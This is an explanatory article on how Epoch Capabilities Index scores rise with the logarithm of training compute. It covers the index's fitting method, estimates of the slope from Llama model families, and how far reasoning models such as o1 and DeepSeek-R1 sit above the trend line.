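# How Epoch Capabilities Index scores scale with training compute

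## What the index measures and how training compute is counted

Language models trained with more computation tend to score higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single measure of general ability. The score rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute. Many reasoning models released since late 2024, which work through a long chain of thought before they answer, score above this line.

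The research organisation Epoch AI computes the index from dozens of benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), by a team from Epoch and Google DeepMind, sets out the method and reports the straight line. Epoch infers the score from an incomplete set of test results, and for many well-known models the compute figure is an outsider's estimate.

### One scale for many benchmarks

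A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a score, usually the percentage that a model gets right. Epoch AI estimates that a benchmark's scores saturate after one to three years, when the best models all score near the maximum and further progress no longer shows. A benchmark that is too hard can't distinguish between models either, because they all score close to zero. In a table that Epoch published in autumn 2025, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 scores 92% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and 1% on OTIS Mock AIME, which imitates an American mathematics competition for strong high-school students. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 91% on OTIS Mock AIME at its high effort setting but only 27% on the much harder FrontierMath. None of these three tests could rank all the models released between those two dates.

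Models that never took the same test can be compared through other models whose tests overlap with theirs. Early open models have GSM8K scores, GPT-5 has FrontierMath scores, and models from the years between took both older and newer tests. Each model that took two tests links their difficulties, and a chain of these links can connect an early open model to GPT-5. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks. Epoch produced some of these scores itself and took the rest from outside sources, including developers' own reports. Epoch acknowledges that developers may publish only their favorable results, and it relies on its own runs and on independent leaderboards, which report scores whether or not they are favorable, to reduce the resulting bias.

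One formula links every model to every benchmark:

score = σ(α(C − D))

Here *score* is the fraction of the benchmark that the model should get right, C is the model's capability (its ECI), and D is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale. The slope α sets how sharply scores rise as capability passes difficulty. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a fraction between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

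Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives an example in which the benchmark ARC-AGI has a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21. For a model with an ECI of 150, C − D is 4.6. Multiplying by 0.21 gives 0.966, and σ(0.966) is about 0.72, so the model should score about 72%. A second benchmark, WeirdML, has the same difficulty but a slope of only 0.08, so the same model should score 59%. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 13 ECI points on ARC-AGI and about 35 on WeirdML. ARC-AGI therefore separates models of similar strength more precisely, but over a narrower range of ECI scores.

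The formula comes from item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who had taken different exams. Test designers normally apply it to single questions, but Ho and colleagues had to use the average score on each benchmark because question-level results are often unavailable. They note that, as a result, splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight in the index.

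### Anchors, entry rules and effort settings

The formula does not determine the scale's zero point or unit. Adding the same number to every capability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, as does multiplying them all by a positive constant and dividing the slopes by that constant. Epoch therefore fixes the scale by setting the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Every other score is relative to those two.

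An ECI score such as 140 is meaningful only in comparison with other scores. In theory, a 10-point gain is equally impressive anywhere on the scale. When Epoch launched the index, 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the "time horizon" measured by the evaluation group METR, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate. Because Epoch fits all the models jointly, new data can slightly change a model's score even if its own results have not changed.

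A model needs at least four benchmark scores between 10% and 90% to enter the index. These scores are first adjusted for each benchmark's range, since random guessing on four-option questions, for example, earns 25%. Once a model qualifies, its scores near 0% and 100% count too. Ho and colleagues earlier required results on at least four benchmarks, but the scores did not have to fall in the informative middle range.

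Many recent models have adjustable effort settings, which control how long they reason before answering and affect their scores. In the autumn 2025 table, Claude Sonnet 4.5 appears twice, at 138.07 without extended reasoning and at 142.50 with a reasoning budget of 32,000 tokens (word fragments). Epoch has since dropped such double entries. According to the news site Aigazine, the index now takes each model's strongest result across all settings. A September 2026 table by Epoch AI is consistent with this, as it has one row per model and no effort labels. The current methodology page does not mention effort settings, so the best-score rule very probably still applies. The rule matters a good deal for comparisons with training compute, because a model's score includes any gains from long reasoning, but its training compute does not include the compute used for that reasoning.

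### The move to a Bayesian fit

The original method used least squares to find the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that minimized the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores, with a mild penalty on extreme values. This gives a single best estimate for each model, so the uncertainty has to be calculated separately. Ho and colleagues set their error bars by calculating how far they could shift a model's capability before the fit became 5% worse.

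On 4 November 2026 Epoch switched to a Bayesian fit, which Emilia Álvarez and Alexander Barry describe in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*. The fit starts from very wide assumptions about each capability and produces a distribution of plausible values. Epoch publishes the mean as the model's ECI, along with a 90% credible interval from the 5th to the 95th percentile. The fit also models some benchmarks as noisier than others, and scores near 0% and 100% as less scattered than scores around 50%. The two anchor models have no interval because their scores are fixed by definition.

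Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the resulting intervals as "better-justified", a claim about what the intervals mean, not how wide they are. Epoch can now put a probability on a ranking. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, for example, had a 72% chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% chance of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. Scores for models stronger than GPT-4 moved by only about one point on average.

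One point is small compared with the uncertainty already in the scores. In the September 2026 table, which predates the switch, the 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 runs from 159.33 to 165.76, or about 6 points. For Meta's LLaMA-7B, a small model from February 2023, it runs from 85.58 to 103.37, or almost 18 points. A line fitted through old and new models together therefore combines imprecise scores for the old models with fairly precise scores for the new ones.

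The new fit's noise model cannot handle scores of exactly 0% or 100%, so Epoch first clips them to 0.1% and 99.9%. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, objected within two weeks to the influence of that choice. The sensitivity could arise because the logistic curve is nearly flat at the top. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.21, expected scores of 99% and 99.9% lie 11 ECI points apart. A model's other results will usually limit this effect, but strong models with several perfect scores are the most exposed to it.

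Both versions of the index use only benchmark results as inputs. Epoch does not include training compute or release dates, and it assumes nothing about how capability relates to them. Any relationship between scores and compute is therefore not built into the calculation.

### What a single number leaves out

A single score averages over differences in a model's abilities, such as being good at code and poor at images. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than their overall capability implied on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which tests work with images. Gemini models showed the opposite tendency. Greg Burnham of Epoch had earlier run a principal components analysis, which identifies the few underlying dimensions along which scores vary most, on essentially the same data. Two components explained most of the variance. The first corresponded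 roughly to general capability. The second, which Burnham named "Claudiness", combined strong coding with weak vision and mathematics.

The single number is good enough for most purposes: on benchmarks with more than 40 results, the formula accounts for 81% of the variation in scores on average. However, it gives low scores to specialised models. DeepSeek Coder 33B and the general-purpose Yi-34B came out on the same day in November 2023 and are almost the same size, but in the September 2026 table the coding model scores 95.57 and the general one 117.04. A specialised model can therefore fall well below the trend line of scores against compute even if its training was efficient.

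### Counting training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into producing a model. The unit is the FLOP, one operation on decimal numbers. For a model whose size and data are public, a rule of thumb gives a good approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and training tokens are the word fragments it processes. Predicting the next token takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many operations, for a total of about six per parameter per token. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so its training took about 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. If a model activates only a fraction of its parameters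 for each token, only the active parameters count.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now rarely publish either number. Epoch can then estimate compute from the hardware, multiplying the number of chips by the length of the run, the peak speed of each chip and the share of that peak that the chips reach in practice. For example, 10,000 chips that each peak at 10^15 operations per second, running for 100 days at 40% of peak, perform about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP. For an undisclosed run, each of these inputs may be a guess, so the estimate can easily be off by a factor of two or more. Anthropic wrote in December 2026 that public estimates for its models have typically been too high.

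For some closed models, Epoch estimated training compute by comparing their benchmark results with those of models whose compute is known. These estimates may be the best available, but they cannot be used as evidence that compute and capability are correlated, because they already assume this. The problem remains even though ECI scores are calculated without using compute.

### Which computation the figure covers

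Pretraining, the first phase of training, has usually been the largest. In it, the model learns to predict trillions of tokens of text. Post-training is everything after that, including training on examples of good answers and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to success. Applying the rule of six to pretraining tokens counts only pretraining compute. This omission mattered little while post-training was small, but it becomes significant once a developer uses a lot of compute for reinforcement learning, because the model must generate long attempts at each problem before it can learn from them.

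Ho and colleagues counted the compute of the final training run. They excluded distilled models, which are trained on the outputs of a stronger model, because this count would leave out the compute used to train the stronger model.

Training compute does not include inference compute, which a finished model uses to answer questions. Inference takes roughly two operations per active parameter for each token the model reads or writes. A 10,000-token answer from Llama 3.1 405B would take about 8 × 10^15 FLOP. That is trivial compared with the training run, but inference compute is needed again for every question and grows with the length of the reply.

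Developers train reasoning models, mainly by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, to write out a long chain of thought before answering. Epoch dates the first ones to September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini. Reasoning models undergo more post-training than their predecessors and use more inference compute per answer. A training-compute figure based mostly on pretraining includes little of the added post-training and none of the inference compute.

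## The straight line between capability and the logarithm of compute

Before Epoch AI had an index, it compared scores on individual benchmarks with estimated training compute. Denain (2025), in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, did this for two benchmarks. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, most models trained with less than 10^24 FLOP did little better than random guessing. Above that level, Epoch AI estimated that scores rose by around 12 percentage points for every tenfold increase in compute. On MATH Level 5, a set of hard mathematics problems, the estimated gain was around 17 points, but scores were much more scattered around the trend.

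Because single benchmarks saturate, a trend in percentage points can't hold for long. ECI has no floor or ceiling, so one line can in principle fit both weak and strong models.

### The equation

Ho and colleagues write the relationship as

C = k ln F + b

Here C is a model's capability, F is its training compute in FLOP, ln is the natural logarithm, and k is the slope of the line. Multiplying compute by ten always adds k × ln 10, or about 2.3k, to capability, whether the increase is from 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP or from 10^25 to 10^26. Each further gain of the same size therefore requires more additional compute than the one before.

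The intercept b is the height of the line, and Ho and colleagues interpret it as the quality of a model's algorithms. For example, Epoch estimates that Meta's Llama 2 70B, from July 2023, used 8.1 × 10^23 FLOP of training compute, and that DeepSeek-V2, from May 2024, used 1.0 × 10^24. They score 113.6 and 124.6 in Epoch AI's September 2026 table. The small difference in compute accounts for about one point of that gap on any of the slopes below, so in the equation the other ten must come from b. In practice b also reflects anything else that the compute figure misses, including errors in the figure itself.

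Ho and colleagues write that capabilities "appear to grow linearly" with log compute when they plot all their models together. They assume a straight line when they estimate k and acknowledge in a footnote that the true relationship might not be linear.

### Three ways to estimate the slope

Ho and colleagues' main method compares models only within a family, where models differ in size but share algorithms and data. Since b should be the same across a family, any difference in capability should come from compute. They had enough data for three families of four models each, all from Meta. The slope was 0.18 for LLaMA, 0.20 for LLaMA 2 and 0.12 for LLaMA 3.1, with an average of 0.168. They could not explain the low LLaMA 3.1 figure and trust it less than the other two, but they had no strong reason to drop it. Allowing distilled models let them add Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family, with a slope of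 0.15, which lowered the average slightly to 0.1625.

Fitting one line through every model that has a compute estimate uses far more data and gives a slope of 0.22 (95% interval 0.19 to 0.24). Ho and colleagues expect this pooled slope to be too high, because later models tend to have both more compute and better algorithms. Suppose k is really 0.168, and a new model has ten times the compute of an old one and a recipe that adds another 0.1 units of capability. Compute then accounts for 0.39 units of the gap and the recipe for 0.10. If we fit a line through the two models, we attribute the whole 0.49 to compute and get a slope of 0.21.

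A third approach fits capability to both compute and release date, using the date as a proxy for better algorithms. With this regression, Ho and colleagues find that capability at fixed compute rises by 0.37 units a year, and that the compute needed for a given capability falls about twentyfold a year. Together these imply a k of 0.37 / ln 20, or about 0.12. They warn that compute and algorithms have improved in step, so a regression can't easily separate their effects. The 0.12 may also be too low, because release dates are exact while many compute figures are rough, and a regression tends to attribute some of a noisy variable's effect to a precise variable that moves with it.

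The within-family average is probably the best single figure, because it avoids both problems and falls between the other two estimates. However, it rests on only three slopes, and treating the three families as a random sample of training recipes gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.06 to 0.27 for the average, which contains every other estimate.

### What the slopes mean in ECI points

The paper uses its own units, in which ECI's two anchor models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, score 1.81 and 2.65 instead of 130 and 150. The 0.84-unit difference equals 20 ECI points, so one unit is about 24 points. The right-hand column below, which is not in the paper, converts the paper's units to ECI points at that rate.

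| Estimate | k | ECI points per tenfold compute |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 10 |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 11 |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 7 |
| Average of the three families | 0.168 | 9 |
| All models pooled | 0.22 (0.19 to 0.24) | 12 (10 to 13) |
| Compute and release date together | about 0.12 (implied) | 7 |

The conversion works reasonably well for other models. The paper's score for the original GPT-4, 1.60, converts to 125.0, compared with 126.2 in Epoch's September 2026 table. GPT-4.5's score converts to 136.7, compared with 137.6 in the table.

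A range of 7 to 12 points leads to very different estimates of how much compute a given gain would take, because k sits in an exponent in that calculation. Covering the 20 points from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 through compute alone would take about 45 times as much compute at k = 0.22, about 150 times at 0.168 and about 1,100 times at 0.12.

### A check against the Llama models

Epoch's September 2026 table allows a rough test because it includes several sizes from each of Meta's families. Llama 2 70B has ten times the parameters of Llama 2 7B and was trained on the same amount of text, so it took ten times the training compute. It scores 113.6 to the smaller model's 98.4, a gain of about 15 points, which is more than any slope in the table above would give. But the 34B model scores 104.6, slightly below the 13B model's 105.6, although it is more than twice as large. A line through all four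 sizes rises by about 13 points per tenfold increase in compute.

The Llama 3.1 scores seem to flatten out:

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | about 7.2 × 10^23 | 115.4 | 104.2 to 121.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 125.5 | 120.1 to 127.3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 129.0 | 124.7 to 130.8 |

The compute for the 8B model is Epoch's figure for Llama 3 8B, its predecessor of the same size. From 8B to 70B, the score rises about 10 points per tenfold increase in compute. From 70B to 405B, it rises only about 5 points per tenfold increase. Raw benchmark scores show a similar slowdown, so the index's formula does not cause it. In Denain's data, the three models score 22%, 39% and 45% on MATH Level 5.

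The intervals are too wide to show whether the three scores depart from a straight line. A line from the 8B model to the 405B model passes through 123.6 at the 70B model's compute, well inside that model's interval. But the three scores are based on many of the same tests, so their errors may be partly shared, and the differences between them could be more certain than the separate intervals suggest.

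If the flattening is real, part of the reason could be that Meta trained all three sizes on roughly 15 trillion tokens, or about 1,900 tokens per parameter for the smallest model and 39 for the largest. A model trained on so much text for its size is probably limited by its parameter count, so enlarging it helps a lot at first and less as size and data come into better balance. Scores might rise more steadily if a developer increased size and data together.

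Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder, which has six sizes in the same table, gives a clearer hint of a curve. Its scores rise from 87.3 at 0.5 billion parameters to 119.2 at 32 billion. If all six models had the same amount of training data, the gain per tenfold increase in compute shrinks at every step, from about 32 points to 16, 15, 11 and 9. These are specialised coding models, which the index handles poorly, and the smallest has an interval from 63 to 99. One straight line can still pass through all six intervals. But a steady decline over five steps is hard to attribute to noise alone, and suggests that the slope may be steeper for very small models than for large ones.

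### How far the scale itself decides the shape

Whether a relationship looks straight depends on the scale of the vertical axis. Rearranging the equation gives F = exp(C/k) × exp(−b/k). If Epoch published exp(C/k) instead of C, the models and their ranking would stay the same, but within a family the score would be directly proportional to compute rather than linear in its logarithm.

An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, makes this objection. It compares ECI to IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 need not be the same increase in intelligence as the step from 85 to 100. The essay argues that modelling assumptions determine the size of the intervals on both scales. Epoch AI holds that the ECI scale is linear, but accepts that other things people care about may not be linear in ECI.

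The line does make a definite claim about benchmark scores. Putting the equation for C into the index's formula gives

score / (1 − score) = constant × F^(αk)

The left-hand side is the odds of a correct answer, and α is the benchmark's slope. If ECI rises linearly with the logarithm of training compute, these odds grow as a fixed power of that compute. For example, ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21 per ECI point and WeirdML has a slope of 0.08. If a model scores 50% on both and a tenfold increase in compute adds 9 ECI points, its scores should rise to about 87% on ARC-AGI and 67% on WeirdML, which can be tested against real scores.

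Epoch calculates the index without using compute, so the method can't have forced index scores and the logarithm of compute into a straight line. Leaving compute out does not show that a point means the same amount of capability everywhere on the scale, since a scale can have uneven intervals whatever data went into it.

Ho and colleagues also tried replacing the S-shaped logistic curve with a clipped linear function, in which a benchmark score rises in a straight line from 0% to 100% and is flat on either side. It explained 86.8% of the variation in scores, compared with 86.4% for the logistic curve, so the exact form of the curve matters little for predicting benchmark scores. But the two functions have nearly the same shape through the middle of a benchmark's range, which provides most of the information, and they would probably share any distortion in the intervals.

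Neither test would easily detect a gentle stretching of the scale. If the scale squeezed weak models together, steeper slopes for easy benchmarks could compensate, and the predicted scores would hardly change. Such a distortion could make a curved trend look straight, or the reverse. Benchmarks with a wide range, such as WeirdML, limit its size but do not remove it.

Evidence from outside the index is more useful here. Ho and colleagues compared their capability scores with METR's time horizons and found that the logarithm of the time horizon rises roughly in a straight line with capability, with an R² of 0.85 (1 would be a perfect fit). With k at 0.168, ten times as much compute would make the time horizon about four times as long. The agreement suggests that the intervals between scores are not arbitrary. This evidence is weaker if both measures share the same flaws, a possibility the essay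 raises about the acceleration both showed in 2024.

Even with a perfect scale, k might not stay constant over time. Ho and colleagues assume that better algorithms raise b without changing k, so an improvement would raise capability equally at every amount of compute. An algorithm that helps more in larger training runs would raise k and make the line steeper. They did not have enough frontier models at very different amounts of compute to test their assumption.

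### Models with unknown compute

A model can appear on the plot only if someone has estimated its training compute. Denain's data has no estimate for any Claude model or for GPT-4o, and many of the estimates for other closed models are imprecise. For GPT-4, Epoch gives 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, with a 90% interval from 8.2 × 10^24 to 4.4 × 10^25, a fivefold range. Epoch estimated Mistral Large's compute from a report that training had cost under €20 million, an assumed rental price of €1.90 per chip-hour and a guess at how efficiently the chips ran. The figure for the Chinese model GLM-4 depends on a speculative parameter count and could be off by a factor of ten either way. A tenfold error corresponds to about 9 ECI points at the average slope. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* labels its least certain figures "Speculative", including some based partly on reported benchmark scores.

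Random errors in compute tend to flatten a fitted line. The effect of the missing models is harder to predict. In the LessWrong discussion of *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a commenter noted that the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, seemed to use about ten times less training compute than the best closed ones. Epoch guessed that this was mainly due to the data. Compute figures are much scarcer for closed models, especially recent ones, and closed developers focus less on models trained with under about 10^25 FLOP. Epoch also prioritizes testing frontier models, so its coverage of smaller ones is patchy.

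Some open models may also score too high for their real ability. Epoch says there is some evidence that their developers optimise more aggressively for benchmarks, which would lift their scores above those of closed models with the same compute. But if closed developers have better training methods, a line based mostly on open models would be too low for closed ones. The available data can't separate these effects.

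Meta published the sizes and training data of its models, so the within-family slopes do not depend on guesses about closed models. However, all three slopes describe one developer's models, and none extends beyond the 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP used to train Llama 3.1 405B, so applying them to larger or closed models is an extrapolation. For many reasoning models, training compute is itself uncertain, and Denain left out OpenAI's o1 because Epoch had no compute estimate for it.

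## How far reasoning models sit above the line

A model's residual is its actual score minus the score that the fitted line predicts from its training compute. This is a vertical distance, in ECI points. We can convert it into a horizontal one: how many times more pretraining compute an older recipe would have needed to reach the same score. That multiple is the compute-equivalent gain. If the line rises s points for every tenfold increase in compute, climbing a gap of g points takes g/s tenfold increases, so

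compute-equivalent gain = 10^(g ÷ s)

For example, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B took 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train, about a fifth as much as Llama 3.1 405B, and both models score about 129 in Epoch AI's September 2026 table. The average within-family slope is 9.2 points per tenfold increase in compute, before rounding. A line with that slope through the Llama model passes through 122.6 at Qwen's compute, so Qwen's residual is 6.4 points above the line. That is equivalent to a compute increase of 10^(6.4 ÷ 9.2), or about 5 times, which matches the actual ratio between the two models' training compute.

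A model's residual means little if its training compute is estimated from benchmark scores, as it is for GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4.5 in Epoch AI's list of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. When Epoch tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, equivalent to about 3 ECI points. Epoch did not use the method for o1, o3 or Gemini 2.5 Pro, because their heavy inference compute raises their scores.

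Comparing a reasoning model with a non-reasoning model built on the same base largely avoids the problem, because the unknown pretraining compute is the same for both. In *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI expected the reasoning models they studied to have used less than 20% more training compute than their counterparts. At the average slope, 20% more compute adds 0.7 points, so the difference between the two models' scores is very close to the difference between their residuals.

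### Pairs built on the same base

The table below applies the conversion to four pairs from the September 2026 data. The three slopes are the pooled slope (12.1 points per tenfold increase in compute), the within-family average (9.2) and the slope implied by the regression on compute and release date (6.6).

| Pair | ECI | Gap | Gain at 12.1 | Gain at 9.2 | Gain at 6.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
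| DeepSeek-V3 to DeepSeek-R1 | 133.1 to 139.7 | 6.6 | 3.5× | 5× | 10× |
| Qwen3-235B Instruct to Thinking (July 2025) | 139.0 to 144.8 | 5.7 | 3× | 4× | 7× |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) to o1 | 128.8 to 142.7 | 13.9 | 14× | 32× | 130× |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (Dec 2024) to Flash Thinking (Jan 2025) | 135.2 to 136.2 | 1.0 | 1.2× | 1.3× | 1.4× |

Because the slope is in an exponent, even a small error in it changes the multiple noticeably, especially when the gap is large. If the true slope were 10% lower than 9.2, R1's multiple would rise from about 5 to 6, and o1's from 32 to 47.

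The scores are also uncertain. The 90% intervals run from 128.6 to 135.6 for V3 and from 137.3 to 140.8 for R1. If the errors in the two scores were independent, R1's lead would be roughly 3 to 11 points, equivalent to roughly 2 to 17 times as much compute at the average slope. With the full range of slopes, this becomes about 2 to 50 times. By the same calculation, o1's lead over GPT-4o is roughly 11 to 19 points, while the range for the Gemini pair includes zero. These ranges may be too wide, since paired models took many of the same tests and some of their errors should cancel out.

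The Qwen3 pair is probably the clearest comparison of the four, because Alibaba released both versions on the same day and they are the same size. DeepSeek's pair, V3 and R1, is harder to interpret. Ho and Berg point out that DeepSeek partly distilled V3 from an early version of R1, which was built on the older DeepSeek-V2.5. V3 therefore already had some of the benefit of reasoning training, which would make the gap too small. R1's training also included supervised fine-tuning (practice on worked examples), which might not count as reasoning training and would then make the gap too large.

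The comparison between GPT-4o and o1 depends on which model OpenAI built o1 from. Epoch thinks this base model was probably at least as capable as GPT-4o. If it was a stronger, unreleased model, part of the 13.9-point gap comes from the base model. Using the November 2024 version of GPT-4o instead of the May version lowers the gap to 13.3 points and the compute multiple at the average slope from 32 to 28.

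OpenAI's earlier o1-preview scores 135.8, only 7.0 points above the May version of GPT-4o, which is about the gain expected from 6 times as much training compute. The full o1, released three months later, nearly doubled that lead. A single figure for the reasoning gain therefore hides large differences between models, even those from the same developer.

The largest multiples also correspond to training runs that nobody had carried out. Epoch roughly estimates that GPT-4o was trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Thirty-two times that would be 1.2 × 10^27, well over twice Epoch's estimate for Grok 3, the largest in the list. Ho and Berg note that there may not be enough text for pretraining runs far beyond the largest ones. A very large compute-equivalent gain therefore expresses the size of an improvement, but doesn't mean that a developer could have achieved the same result with more chips.

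### Estimates from single benchmarks

Ho and Berg measured the gain from scores on individual benchmarks rather than from ECI. They fitted an S-shaped curve relating benchmark score to pretraining compute for models in one developer's series, such as OpenAI's GPT models. They then found the compute at which the curve reaches a reasoning model's score, and divided it by the compute of the non-reasoning counterpart to get the compute-equivalent gain.

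The gain from GPT-4o to o1 at high effort was about ninefold on GPQA Diamond. Ho and Berg repeated the estimate on MATH Level 5 and OTIS Mock AIME, adding o1-preview, o1 at medium effort and o3, and found gains on the order of tenfold for the early reasoning models. They had no Mock AIME result for o1 at high effort. They considered the o3 comparison the most speculative, because OpenAI may have built o3 on GPT-4.1 instead of GPT-4o.

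The ninefold figure is well below the 32-fold ECI estimate for o1 at the average slope, but fairly close to the 14-fold estimate at the pooled slope. The pooled slope is probably the fairer comparison, because both the pooled line and a curve through successive GPT models include some algorithmic progress in the apparent effect of compute, which makes the reasoning gain look smaller. Ho and Berg acknowledge that ignoring other algorithmic progress could lead them to underestimate.

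Ho and Berg could not extend the method to most other developers. They had too few data points for Qwen, DeepSeek and Grok, no compute estimates for Gemini, and no clear reasoning model in the Llama series. The one other comparison they could make was between Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This comparison assumes that 3.7 is essentially 3.5 with reasoning training added. They found this plausible because Anthropic described 3.7, with its extended thinking mode switched off, as an "upgraded version" of 3.5.

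The Claude estimates ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central value of around 10. In the September 2026 table, the same two models score 134.3 and 141.8, a gap of 7.5 points that corresponds to 4 to 14 times, depending on the slope. The agreement offers only limited reassurance because both calculations use many of the same benchmark results.

Ho and Berg used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can answer with or without extended thinking, to try to separate the effects of training and longer reasoning. They divided the gain with extended thinking by the gain without it and found that the two effects were about equal. Because these gains multiply, an even split of a tenfold gain would be about 3.2 times from each.

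The share of the gain credited to training includes some extra inference compute, because 3.7 wrote two to three times as many tokens as 3.5 even without extended thinking. Extended thinking increased 3.7's output by a further 10 to 20 times. The measured gain also tended to grow with the token budget, so a different budget would have changed both the total gain and the share credited to training.

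The gain varied a lot between benchmarks. With a budget of 64,000 tokens, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained four times as much on Mock AIME as on GPQA Diamond. Reasoning models did barely better than non-reasoning ones on a creative writing benchmark and on GeoBench, where a model has to work out where a photograph was taken.

Ho and Berg compared the average scores of reasoning models and their non-reasoning counterparts on every benchmark in Epoch's collection that had results for both. Reasoning models showed essentially no improvement on about 10% of the benchmarks, but on most of the others they scored more than five percentage points higher. An ECI gap averages over these differences, so it will understate the gain in competition mathematics and overstate it in locating photographs. The gap also depends on which benchmarks Epoch includes. Ho and Berg warn that benchmarks tend to consist of closed-ended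 problems with checkable answers, where reasoning models do best, so the average gain on real work could be smaller.

Ho and Berg describe their estimates as highly uncertain, citing the shortage of data, possible contamination (test questions leaking into training data) and doubts about which models form pairs. The estimates may also be partly circular, because Epoch's listed compute figures for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet come from benchmark scores. If Ho and Berg used those figures, their curves partly reproduce the relationship they were meant to measure. Even so, considerable error would not eliminate a tenfold gain. For example, an error of 2.2 times in GPT-4o's compute would change a ninefold gain to about 4 or 20 if the curve stayed the same.

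### Overlap between the two groups

Some non-reasoning models also score above the line, so a positive residual alone does not identify a reasoning model. Epoch AI found that DeepSeek-R1 beat older models of equal compute on GPQA Diamond and MATH Level 5, but so did Phi-4 and Mistral Small 3, which are not reasoning models. Qwen2.5-72B, another non-reasoning model, scores 6.4 points above the Llama line, almost as large a gap as R1's lead over DeepSeek-V3.

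Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model that Microsoft released in December 2024, is a more extreme case. It scores 131.0, two points above Llama 3.1 405B, which has 29 times as many parameters. If Microsoft had trained it on as much text as Meta used, the Llama line would put it at about 115.5. Its actual score is more than 15 points higher, a larger gap than o1's lead over GPT-4o. Even the bottom of Phi-4's 90% interval, 125.3, is almost 10 points above the line. However, Microsoft relied heavily on synthetic text from other models, and Phi-4's training compute does not include the compute that went into those models.

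Phi-4's residual and o1's lead are also not directly comparable. The residual contains every improvement since Llama 3.1 405B, including better data, while o1's lead is measured from a base that already had many such improvements. Matched pairs are therefore better evidence about reasoning training than raw residuals.

DeepSeek's own releases further blur the boundary between reasoning and non-reasoning models. Its March 2025 update of V3 scores 137.1, four points above the original and more than halfway to R1, although it does not work through a long chain of thought before answering. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) describes the reasoning split as "not a perfectly clean dichotomy", because several changes in how developers trained and ran their models came within the same few months. For its September 2026 trend lines, Epoch AI counted every model released after GPT-4.5,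 in February 2025, as a reasoning model. That rule includes the March V3 and also Grok 3, which Epoch dates to April 2025. Grok 3 scores 139.1, almost exactly the 139.0 that the Llama line predicts from its estimated 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP.

Reasoning models also differ widely from one another. Ho and colleagues estimate that GPT-5 used around a fifth of the training compute of Grok 4, which xAI released a month earlier, and performed similarly. In the September 2026 table, GPT-5 scores 150.0 and Grok 4 scores 146.9. At the average slope, a fivefold difference in compute corresponds to 6.4 points, so GPT-5's residual exceeds Grok 4's by about 9.5 points, more than the gap between DeepSeek's V3 and R1. Ho and colleagues caution against treating such a difference in compute as a rate of progress. A fivefold reduction every month would compound to a reduction of 5^12, or about 240 million times, in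 a year.

A model's residual can depend heavily on the compute estimate, as it does for GPT-4.5, OpenAI's last large model before the switch to reasoning. Epoch's figure of 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, inferred from benchmark scores, would put GPT-4.5 at 131.1 on the Llama line. It scores 137.6, for a residual of 6.5 points. But in later work on OpenAI's compute spending, Epoch AI estimated that the training run used 40,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. At 40% of peak speed, this comes to between 1.2 × 10^26 and 5.6 × 10^26 FLOP, or two to nine times the earlier figure. The residual then falls to between about +4 and −2 points.

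GPT-5 has no comparable compute figure, but Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that GPT-5's final training run was very likely smaller than GPT-4.5's. The article also estimates that reasoning techniques cut the pretraining compute needed for a given level of performance roughly tenfold, but cautions that this estimate rests on limited data and varies by benchmark.

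If GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5, its residual must exceed GPT-4.5's by at least 12.4 points, the difference between their scores, whatever GPT-4.5's true compute was. This gap is equivalent to at least 11 times as much compute at the pooled slope, or at least 22 times at the average within-family slope. Some of it may come from improvements other than reasoning training, since OpenAI released GPT-5 more than five months after GPT-4.5.

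## What explains the gap: post-training, inference compute or other causes

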